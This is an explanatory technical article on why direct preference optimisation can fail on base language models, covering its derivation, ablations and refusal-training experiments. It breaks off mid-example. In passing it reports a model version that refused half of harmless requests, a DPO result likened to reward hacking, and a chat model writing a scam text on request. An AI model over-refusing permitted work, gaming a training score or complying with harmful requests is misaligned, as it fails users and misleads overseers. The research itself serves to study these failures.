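# Why preference optimisation can break base language models, and whether base models can represent safety preferences

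## Base models, preference pairs and the DPO objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a better ("chosen") answer and a worse ("rejected") one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. Developers use DPO to improve helpfulness and style. They also use it for safety, with pairs in which the chosen answer declines a harmful request and the rejected one complies.

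People normally apply DPO late in training, to a model that already answers questions. Some apply it instead to a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The resulting model may repeat itself, never stop or produce nonsense, or it may be fluent but no safer than before. The cause may be the training procedure, the preference data, or the lack of a usable distinction between safe and unsafe answers in the base model. Telling these causes apart requires a fairly exact understanding of what DPO computes and how much that depends on the starting model.

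### What a base model does with a request

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Pretraining raises the probability of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. A base model is a model that has only been pretrained.

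Base models treat instructions as text to complete, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, to which a base model might add the same question about Germany and then Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, since questions in documents often come in lists. Fortune (2022) described the same behaviour in GPT-3, which might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more phrases like the request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) partly attributed the problem to the training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to perform a user's task safely.

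A base model can still contain the relevant knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly names George W. Bush when continuing a sentence about who was US president in 2006, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama 3.1 model, answers in two sentences and stops.

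A base model generates text until it happens to produce an end-of-sequence token or fills its context window. Lambert includes an exercise in which the reader trains a one-billion-parameter base model on ordinary requests and answers, printing its output during training. Before the first update, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed speaker markers. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers that end. Rambling and endless text are therefore expected from an undamaged base model. If they appear after DPO, then DPO may have broken something, or it may only have failed to teach the model to answer concisely and stop. One needs a sample of the model's output from before DPO to tell which.

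The category of base models has also become less clearly defined. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on the subject notes that newer base models are more flexible because of better data mixtures and midtraining, a late stage of training on selected text. Results from a 2023 base model may therefore not apply to one from 2026.

### The usual training sequence

Developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to turn a base model into one that answers requests. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on example requests with good answers. Developers normally compute the loss only on the answer, so that the model learns to produce only that part. A chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers, shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The resulting model is called instruction-tuned, as are models that are trained further after SFT. *Position* (2025), a paper on how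 to evaluate base models, similarly defines base models as those that have only been pretrained, and calls a model with any later stage of training an "instruct" model.

Preference training comes after SFT, which gives the model one answer to imitate token by token. Preference training compares whole answers, so it also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, established the method that later work followed. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then trained a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs the labellers would prefer, and used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to raise the predicted reward of the model's answers. The labellers preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to outputs from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. By Lambert's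 account, InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and then about a million preference pairs.

Recent models still run SFT before preference optimisation, even where the methods differ. *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a European Portuguese model trained with about 14,000 steps of SFT, then DPO on 478,000 preference pairs drawn from a mixture that included several safety datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports SFT followed by Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO. *Value Drifts* (2025), a study of how post-training changes the values that models express, calls this order common practice and gives training stability and overall performance as the reasons. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025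 models that used DPO or a related method, though he regards it as a way to get a solid model, not the best one. Running DPO on a base model therefore departs from normal practice, and DPO's good record comes mostly from models that had SFT first.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they arise. Rafailov and colleagues, like most of the RLHF literature, suppose that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly, and that judges tend to prefer the answer with the higher reward. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. If two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

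$$P(y_1 \succ y_2)=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the judge has a 50% chance of preferring $y_1$. If the reward of $y_1$ is higher by 1.2, the chance is $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%, and the model treats the other 23% of judgements as noise. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 101.2 and 100 give the same probability as rewards of 1.2 and 0.

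To build an explicit reward model, developers take a language model, usually the SFT model, add a small output head that produces one number $r$ per answer, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the preference pairs. In RLHF, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

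### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the objective that RLHF already had. Write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when preference training began, and $D$ is the dataset that supplies the prompts. The aim is to find the model $\pi$ that maximises

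$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so the left-hand term is the average reward of answers drawn from $\pi$. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over those same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and that without the penalty the model being trained may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

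Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right is the reference probability of each answer, scaled up or down according to its reward. Added up over all answers, these products do not come to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. The whole expression then becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence never falls below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible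 model is the repaired distribution itself:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right)$$

As a toy example, suppose a harmful request has only two possible answers, a refusal with reference probability 10% and a compliant answer with 90%, and the refusal's reward is higher by 1.2. The optimal model refuses 27% of the time with $\beta=1$, 55% with $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$. If the reference probability of the refusal is instead one in a million, the optimal model refuses only 14% of the time, even with $\beta=0.1$ and the same reward. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward and $\beta$, so an answer that the starting model makes nearly impossible stays rare unless its reward is very large or $\beta$ is very small.

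Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

An answer's reward is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the optimal model makes it than the reference does, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt and uses only the difference of their rewards, so that awkward last term cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains nothing except two language models. DPO puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the preference pairs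 by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The implicit reward of an answer $y$ is

$$u(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big)\big]$$

In this loss, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and the average runs over the preference pairs. The difference $u(y_w)-u(y_l)$ is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

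Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. To reach a margin of 1.2, which again corresponds to a 77% preference, with $\beta=0.1$, training must raise the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of $e^{12}$, about 160,000, over its value in the reference model. If each answer is a hundred tokens long, this requires a relative shift in log-probability of only 0.12 per token on average. With $\beta=0.5$, a factor of 11 is enough. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model.

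The proof that DPO solves the RLHF problem applies to the optimal model and gives little information about how training proceeds on a finite dataset. The DPO loss has no term that measures KL divergence during training. It uses the probabilities of only two fixed answers per prompt, so the probabilities of other answers change only as a side effect of the updates. The margin between the two answers is also a difference, so it can widen while the chosen answer becomes less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

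### Why the implicit reward starts at zero

Training begins with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so every ratio in the loss is 1 and its logarithm is 0. All implicit rewards and margins are therefore zero. Since $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, the loss on each pair starts at $-\log\tfrac12=\log 2\approx 0.693$, regardless of $\beta$ or the data.

If a base model gives a particular refusal a log-probability of −40 and a particular harmful answer −60, the refusal is several hundred million times more likely. The implicit rewards are still $\beta(-40+40)=0$ and $\beta(-60+60)=0$, because the base model is also the reference model. Both rewards would also be zero if the two log-probabilities were swapped.

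The DPO paper proves that if a reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, then for any reward function there is *some* model $\pi$ whose log-ratio to the reference reproduces that reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The reward therefore depends on both models. Before DPO training, a base model compared with itself gives every answer a reward of zero, so it is not yet a reward model in DPO's sense, whatever its raw probabilities are. The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", can be misread as saying that every language model already contains a reward function, which DPO extracts.

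SimPO, a later variant that *Value Drifts* describes, defines the implicit reward differently. It drops the reference model and uses the length-normalised log-probability under the current model, so a base model ranks answers even before any preference training. Neither reward measures whether the model's internal states separate safe answers from unsafe ones, which is another sense in which it might represent a preference.

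The gap between implicit reward and raw probability also persists after training. Suppose the refusal's log-probability starts at −60 and the harmful answer's at −40, and DPO moves them to −50 and −45. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are now +1.0 and −0.5, so the margin is 1.5 and the loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20. The model now ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but it is still about 150 times more likely to produce the harmful answer than the refusal.

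The gradient of the loss shows what the earliest updates do. Writing $m$ for the margin,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with a weight $\sigma(-m)$ that is larger for pairs the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. At the first step, however, the weight is one half for every pair, including pairs that the starting model's raw probabilities already order correctly.

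### What the original paper assumed about the starting model

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both answers in each pair, and people then label them. Pairs are on-policy if they are sampled from the model that is about to train on them, and off-policy otherwise. Developers would rather reuse public datasets than collect new labels, and the answers in those datasets come from SFT models. Rafailov and colleagues therefore recommend using the SFT model that generated the answers as the reference whenever it is available. When it is not, they recommend fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen answers alone and starting DPO from there.

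They followed this advice in their dialogue experiment, which used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a pair of answers from an unidentified language model. No matching SFT model existed, so they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small base model, on the chosen answers before running DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the dataset's own chosen answers. The other two experiments, on film reviews and on summaries of forum posts, also began from fine-tuned models, so the paper doesn't include a test of DPO on an untouched base model. It is also only a weak test of safety, because GPT-4 compared the dialogue answers for helpfulness.

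Rafailov and colleagues say the extra fine-tuning is meant to reduce distribution shift, here the difference between the model that wrote the answers and the reference model. They do not present it as a way to teach the model to answer requests or to stop, although fine-tuning on complete answers could plausibly do both. Someone who skips this step and trains a base model on a public dataset still has a well-defined loss, because a language model gives every string some positive probability, but can no longer assume that the starting model is at all likely to write the answers in the data.

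### Three explanations for failure

When DPO on a base model goes badly, the training process may be responsible. The loss acts only on differences within pairs, but chosen and rejected answers usually share the features a base model lacks, such as addressing the request, being grammatical and coming to an end. DPO pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, so its effects on these shared features should largely cancel. Large updates on improbable text may also damage the model's existing fluency. If this explanation is right, the same pairs would work after SFT.

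Alternatively, the base model may not represent safety in a form that DPO can use. After pretraining, the model's internal representations may not distinguish safe answers from harmful ones, or may distinguish them only as kinds of text that different authors write. DPO would then have no general distinction to strengthen, and could lower the loss by memorising the pairs or relying on surface features. The implicit reward is zero at the start of training for every model, so it is not evidence for this explanation.

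The preference data may also be the problem. DPO fits whatever the labels encode. If some labels are wrong, or if the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones mainly in length or tone, successful training will produce a model that is wordier or more polite but no safer. The same pairs would also cause this problem in an instruction-tuned model. The loss can fall in all of these cases, so a falling loss does not help to distinguish them.

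## What happens when DPO is run without instruction tuning first

People who say that DPO failed on a base model may mean that the model now writes incoherent or endless text, does more of what it was trained to avoid, refuses everything, or behaves just as it did before. These outcomes need different remedies, and a single benchmark score may not show which one occurred.

### Four kinds of failure and how to measure them

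The most direct measure of endless text is the share of answers that reach an end-of-sequence token before the length limit. Average length and the share of repeated three-word sequences also help. Researchers often measure incoherence with perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability. Garbled text usually has high perplexity, but text that repeats one ordinary sentence can have low perplexity. All of these also need to be measured before training, for comparison.

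Prompting a model with the wrong chat template can also produce what looks like collapse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, given SFT with a single template. Under three unfamiliar templates, the average probability the model gave to its own tokens fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Asked about a football club, it invented a fan-forum thread with a made-up web address. This model had had no preference training, but someone who ran DPO on it and then tested it with the wrong template could easily have blamed DPO.

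Researchers can detect a shift to the opposite behaviour by comparing how often the model complies with the same harmful requests before and after training. The starting model has to refuse at least sometimes, because a model that already complies with everything can't get worse on this measure. That makes the shift hard to see in many base models. Experiments that train on a single prompt avoid the problem by tracking the probabilities of particular answers.

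Detecting a model that refuses everything requires measuring both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones. One version of the Manacá model refused all 16 harmful test requests, so it would have looked like the best version on safety alone, but it also refused half of 34 harmless ones. That version came from SFT on refusals, so DPO isn't the only method that can cause over-refusal. Refusal counts can also be wrong. Menezes and colleagues reread six answers from a later version that their automatic check had not recognised as refusals, and found that four were refusals in unusual wording.

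If nothing has changed, the model's own answers to held-out requests will show it, but the training metrics may not.

These measures can also mislead when read separately, because broken text often looks safe. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on to reduce gender bias in Llama-2-7B. It also appeared to eliminate toxicity, with the share of test prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation falling from 100% to zero. But the repetition score rose from 0.044 to 0.575, and Arif and colleagues warn against counting the result as a real improvement. A toxicity classifier gives a perfect score to a model that only repeats a harmless phrase, so evaluations need to measure safety and fluency on the same outputs.

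### The Zephyr ablation

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023) ran the best-known test of DPO without SFT in *Zephyr*, where they built a chat model from Mistral 7B, then a leading small base model. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Because a range of other models wrote the answers, the pairs were off-policy for Mistral 7B.

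They trained four versions of the model and scored them on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
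| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback", but their sample outputs suggest a narrower problem. Asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place, the DPO-only model gave a correct answer, word for word the same as that of the model that had SFT first. It then repeatedly printed the chat template's markers for the system, user and assistant turns. It also answered the follow-up question fluently before printing the markers over and over. Tunstall and colleagues describe this as a failure to learn the chat template. GPT-4 rates the whole output, so the text after the answer may account for much of the low score, although one example isn't enough to tell how much.

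The table also has no row for untouched Mistral 7B, so we can't tell whether DPO made the base model worse, improved it or barely changed it. For comparison, StableLM-Tuned-α, a 7B model with SFT, scored 2.75 on MT-Bench. The ablation shows only that DPO on these pairs was a poor substitute for SFT.

DPO also added less after SFT than one might expect. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.4 points, well within the reported uncertainty of about 1.2, and the MT-Bench score by 0.36. (The released Zephyr model, which had three epochs of DPO instead of one, did better on both.) Most of the difference between the top and bottom rows therefore comes from SFT, which also gave the model about 200,000 extra conversations to learn from. These results do not measure safety, which Tunstall and colleagues say they did not consider. The finished model wrote a scam text message on request, with a disclaimer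 at the end.

### Other losses on the same base models

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the loss sometimes makes a large difference when a base model is trained on preference data, which would not happen if the model could not learn from that data at all. The paper's method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses answers individually labelled desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. One can convert a preference dataset to this form by labelling chosen answers desirable and rejected ones undesirable.

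Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion, with and without SFT, on a mixture of three public datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those that SFT would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that without SFT, DPO models tended to ramble and invent entire conversations. DPO made answers much longer, while KTO kept them about the same length, so DPO seems to have made the rambling worse. KTO alone beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. On the 13B and 30B models, KTO alone was also competitive with SFT followed by KTO, and no other method they tested was competitive with its own SFT-first version. The Pythia models showed no significant difference between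 KTO and DPO. The researchers suggest that KTO's advantage appears only above some minimum model capacity.

The two losses start out almost identically. Let $r$ be an answer's implicit reward divided by $\beta$, which is the change in its log-probability since training began. With the default settings and constants omitted, the KTO loss on that answer is

$$-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big)\ \text{if desirable},\qquad -\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big)\ \text{if undesirable}$$

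where $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. At the start, $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero. On a dataset of pairs, KTO therefore pushes chosen answers up and rejected ones down with equal force, in the same direction as DPO.

DPO and KTO behave differently once the probabilities have moved. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 10 and the rejected answer's by 60. The DPO margin is 5, so the weight on the pair has fallen to $\sigma(-5)$, about 0.7%, and DPO changes either answer's probability little from then on. With $z_0$ at zero, KTO still pushes the chosen answer up, about 80 times harder than it pushes the rejected one down, because it weights each answer by its own reward. This can restore the probability of a good answer and of the features it shares with bad ones, such as ending. That may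 be part of why KTO models rambled less, though Ethayarajh and colleagues did not test this.

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared four losses starting from Mistral 7B, with results that fit the same idea. It used essentially the same UltraFeedback pairs as the Zephyr team. Besides DPO and KTO, it tested IPO, which pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, and CPO, which drops the reference model and adds the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answers. Without SFT, DPO and IPO did poorly on MT-Bench, while KTO and CPO did about as well as they did after SFT.

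DPO and IPO depend only on the difference between the two answers in a pair. KTO gives the chosen answer its own target, and CPO includes SFT in its loss, which helps explain why CPO can do without a separate SFT stage. The pattern suggests that DPO goes wrong on base models at least partly because its loss does not separately push up the probability of the chosen answer. However, the evidence comes from one base model, one dataset and one dialogue benchmark, and settings such as the learning rate can matter as much as the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance was more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that the best rate for KTO was usually two to ten times that for DPO.

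Saeidi and colleagues also give evidence that DPO does not destroy a base model's knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, Mistral 7B scored 63.1 after DPO alone, 60.9 after SFT alone and 59.9 after SFT and then DPO. With the other three losses, scores were also 2.6 to 3.5 points higher when the loss was applied directly to the base model than when it was applied after SFT. A multiple-choice test mostly measures whether the model can pick the right option, so a model can score well and still be unable to end a conversation. This is consistent with the Zephyr sample, where correct answers were followed by endless markers.

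They ran the same losses on an instruction-tuned model too. Compared with the other starting points, it made a notable difference only to truthfulness.

All the base models in the direct comparisons date from 2023, and newer ones may behave differently. Ethayarajh and colleagues report figures for Llama-3 8B, a base model from 2024. KTO alone scored 11.3 on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, against 10.6 when SFT came first, but it did slightly worse on school mathematics (57.9 against 60.2). They give no matching figures for DPO. Rerunning the comparison on a current base model, this time with the untouched model included, would show whether DPO still produces rambling.

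### Toxicity in models that only continue text

DPO doesn't always need SFT first. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used DPO to reduce toxicity in GPT-2, which had only been pretrained.

The task is one likely reason for the different result. To be less toxic, GPT-2 only had to continue text in a milder way, without having to recognise a request, follow a template or stop at the right moment. The model already had the features that toxic and non-toxic continuations share, so it did not matter that DPO gives little signal about them.

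The source of the preference pairs may also matter. If the model could plausibly have written both continuations in a pair, both start with a reasonable probability, and DPO only has to shift probability from one to the other. The UltraFeedback answers were less like what Mistral 7B would write, because models such as Claude wrote them in the style of an assistant. Comparing GPT-2 with Zephyr can't separate this effect from the effect of the task.

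Arif and colleagues ran toxicity experiments that are a useful intermediate case. They also trained on continuations, using prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings, some of which tend to draw toxic continuations. The rejected texts came from the model being trained, and the chosen ones came from a detoxified version of it. They kept a pair only if the chosen text was clearly less toxic than the rejected one and acceptable on its own. This setting should suit DPO because the task is familiar, the labels are clean and the text is close to what the model already writes.

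Even so, DPO alone lowered toxicity but greatly increased perplexity. SFT alone kept the text fluent but left toxicity near its original level, while SFT followed by DPO produced low toxicity with much less loss of fluency. Arif and colleagues compare the DPO-only result to reward hacking, in which training raises a score in an unintended way. So preference pairs that suit the model do not by themselves prevent DPO from degrading its text.

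Several details limit how far this result carries over to ordinary DPO. Arif and colleagues did not change the model's weights. They trained a prefix, a block of numbers equivalent to 50 tokens that the model processes before the prompt, and compared the model with the prefix to the same model without it. In normal DPO the implicit rewards start at zero, but here they need not, because the prefix already influences the output before DPO begins. But removing the prefix restores the original model exactly, so DPO can make a model produce bad text without erasing anything it learned in pretraining.

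Arif and colleagues tested toxicity on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, which they describe as pretrained models without safety modifications. They do not say which of these they used to compare DPO alone with the other recipes, and they show the perplexity rise only in a chart. With the full recipe, the share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation from Llama-2-7B fell from 99% to 13%, while perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9. On Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 98% to 46%, and perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4. Some fluency was therefore lost even with SFT. They tested refusal on instruction-tuned models, so their results show little about whether DPO can teach a base model to refuse.

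### Three failed attempts on Manacá

The Manacá project did set out to teach refusal with DPO, and Menezes and colleagues report that it failed three times.

In their first attempt, they used pairs from the harmful part of GigaVerbo, a Portuguese dataset, with no text from the model. They report only that the model over-optimised and did not improve. In another attempt, they built on-policy pairs that had a good refusal as the chosen answer and the model's own harmful answer as the rejected one. A short run of 24 steps had almost no effect. A run of 153 steps at twice the learning rate brought training accuracy (the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward) to almost 100% and the average margin to 1.03. The model then refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests, and its answers did not change even on four prompts from its training set. The remaining attempt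 used about 28,000 third-party pairs along with a second public dataset, and did not make the model safer either.

In the on-policy run, the average implicit reward of the refusals was +0.85 with $\beta=0.1$, so their log-probability had risen by 8.5 on average, making a typical refusal about 5,000 times more likely than before DPO. The harmful answers had become about six times less likely. Since the chosen answers gained probability, likelihood displacement cannot be the explanation. The refusals may have been so improbable at the start that a factor of 5,000 was not enough. Menezes and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The training metric compares two existing, complete answers, whereas in free generation the first few tokens largely decide whether the model refuses, and the opening of a compliant answer was still much more likely than that of a refusal.

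A margin has no maximum, so the margin of 1.03 isn't "perfect", as they call it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a preference of only 74%, and the loss on a pair with that margin is still 0.31, down from 0.69. The near-perfect accuracy means only that almost every pair was in the right order. Longer training might have changed the outputs. With only 16 test prompts, the result is also compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 19%. Near-perfect training accuracy doesn't predict failure either, since the Zephyr team trained their best chat model well past the point where it reached that accuracy.

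Manacá's starting checkpoints affect what we can conclude about base models. The attempt with third-party pairs began from a model that had already had SFT on 291,000 examples. Menezes and colleagues do not name the starting checkpoints of the two earlier attempts, but the on-policy pairs included the model's own harmful answers to requests, which suggests that it had been through SFT too. All three attempts are best read as cases where DPO failed on an instruction-tuned model without making it collapse. SFT on general instructions therefore does not guarantee that DPO will then teach refusal.

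The same SFT model did learn to refuse when Menezes and colleagues gave it further SFT on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general instructions. Before this step, the model had refused about 1% to 3% of 218 held-out harmful requests. The final version refused 97% of them, along with 9% of 184 harmless requests. The model was therefore capable of refusing, but DPO had not trained it to do so, at least with the pairs and settings they tried.

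## How the DPO loss can lower the probability of the preferred answer

DPO often makes chosen answers less probable than they were before training, even while the loss keeps falling. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers in a pair towards zero. In Manacá's on-policy run, however, DPO made the chosen refusals more probable, though not by enough to change the output.

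Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Under their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The lost probability goes to other answers. Displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen ones, such as one polite refusal in place of another. It is catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance opposite in meaning, as when a model trained to refuse a harmful request becomes more likely to give instructions for it.

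### The loss depends only on the margin

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and that before training the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35. Here are two places where training might end up:

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −38 | −45 | 1.2 | 0.263 |
| Outcome B | −50 | −57 | 1.2 | 0.263 |

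The chosen answer has become about 7 times more probable in outcome A and about 22,000 times less probable in outcome B. The loss is the same in both because it depends only on the margin, and someone who logs only the loss, the margin and the training accuracy can't tell them apart.

To see why training might lead to outcome B, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers with respect to the model's parameters. In this notation, the DPO gradient given earlier is $-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w-g_l)$ for a single pair. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

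$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\eta\beta\,\sigma(-m)\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ measures how far the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. When it is large, an update that makes the rejected answer less probable tends to do the same to the chosen one. A small DPO step on the pair lowers the chosen answer's probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$. The step still widens the margin between the answers, because the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's is a positive multiple of $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative.

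The condition can hold only if the rejected answer's gradient is longer than the chosen answer's. For example, if the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, their inner product is 1.2. This exceeds the chosen gradient's squared length of 1, so the chosen answer's probability falls. Training tends to create this imbalance. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores is close to zero when the model already gives that token nearly all its probability, and large when the token is improbable. If DPO makes the chosen tokens likely and the rejected tokens unlikely, the chosen answer's gradient shrinks while the rejected answer's stays large.

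In 2024, Feng, Qin and colleagues described a related imbalance in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. The loss depends on $\log\pi(y_w)-\log\pi(y_l)$, so its sensitivity to the chosen answer's probability, $\pi(y_w)$, is $\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w)$ times its sensitivity to the rejected answer's probability, $\pi(y_l)$. When the rejected answer is 100 times less probable than the chosen one, the loss is 100 times more sensitive to the rejected answer's probability. This alone doesn't show that the chosen answer's probability will fall, because training adjusts shared parameters and cannot set the two probabilities separately.

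### How similar answers move together

A toy model shows how training on a preference for one word can raise the probability of its opposite. The model has a single hidden number $h$, which training can change, and three possible answers, whose scores follow fixed formulas: $-h$ for "No", $-2h$ for "Never" and $2h$ for "Yes". The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. At $h=-1$, the model answers "Never" 72% of the time, "No" 27% and "Yes" 1%.

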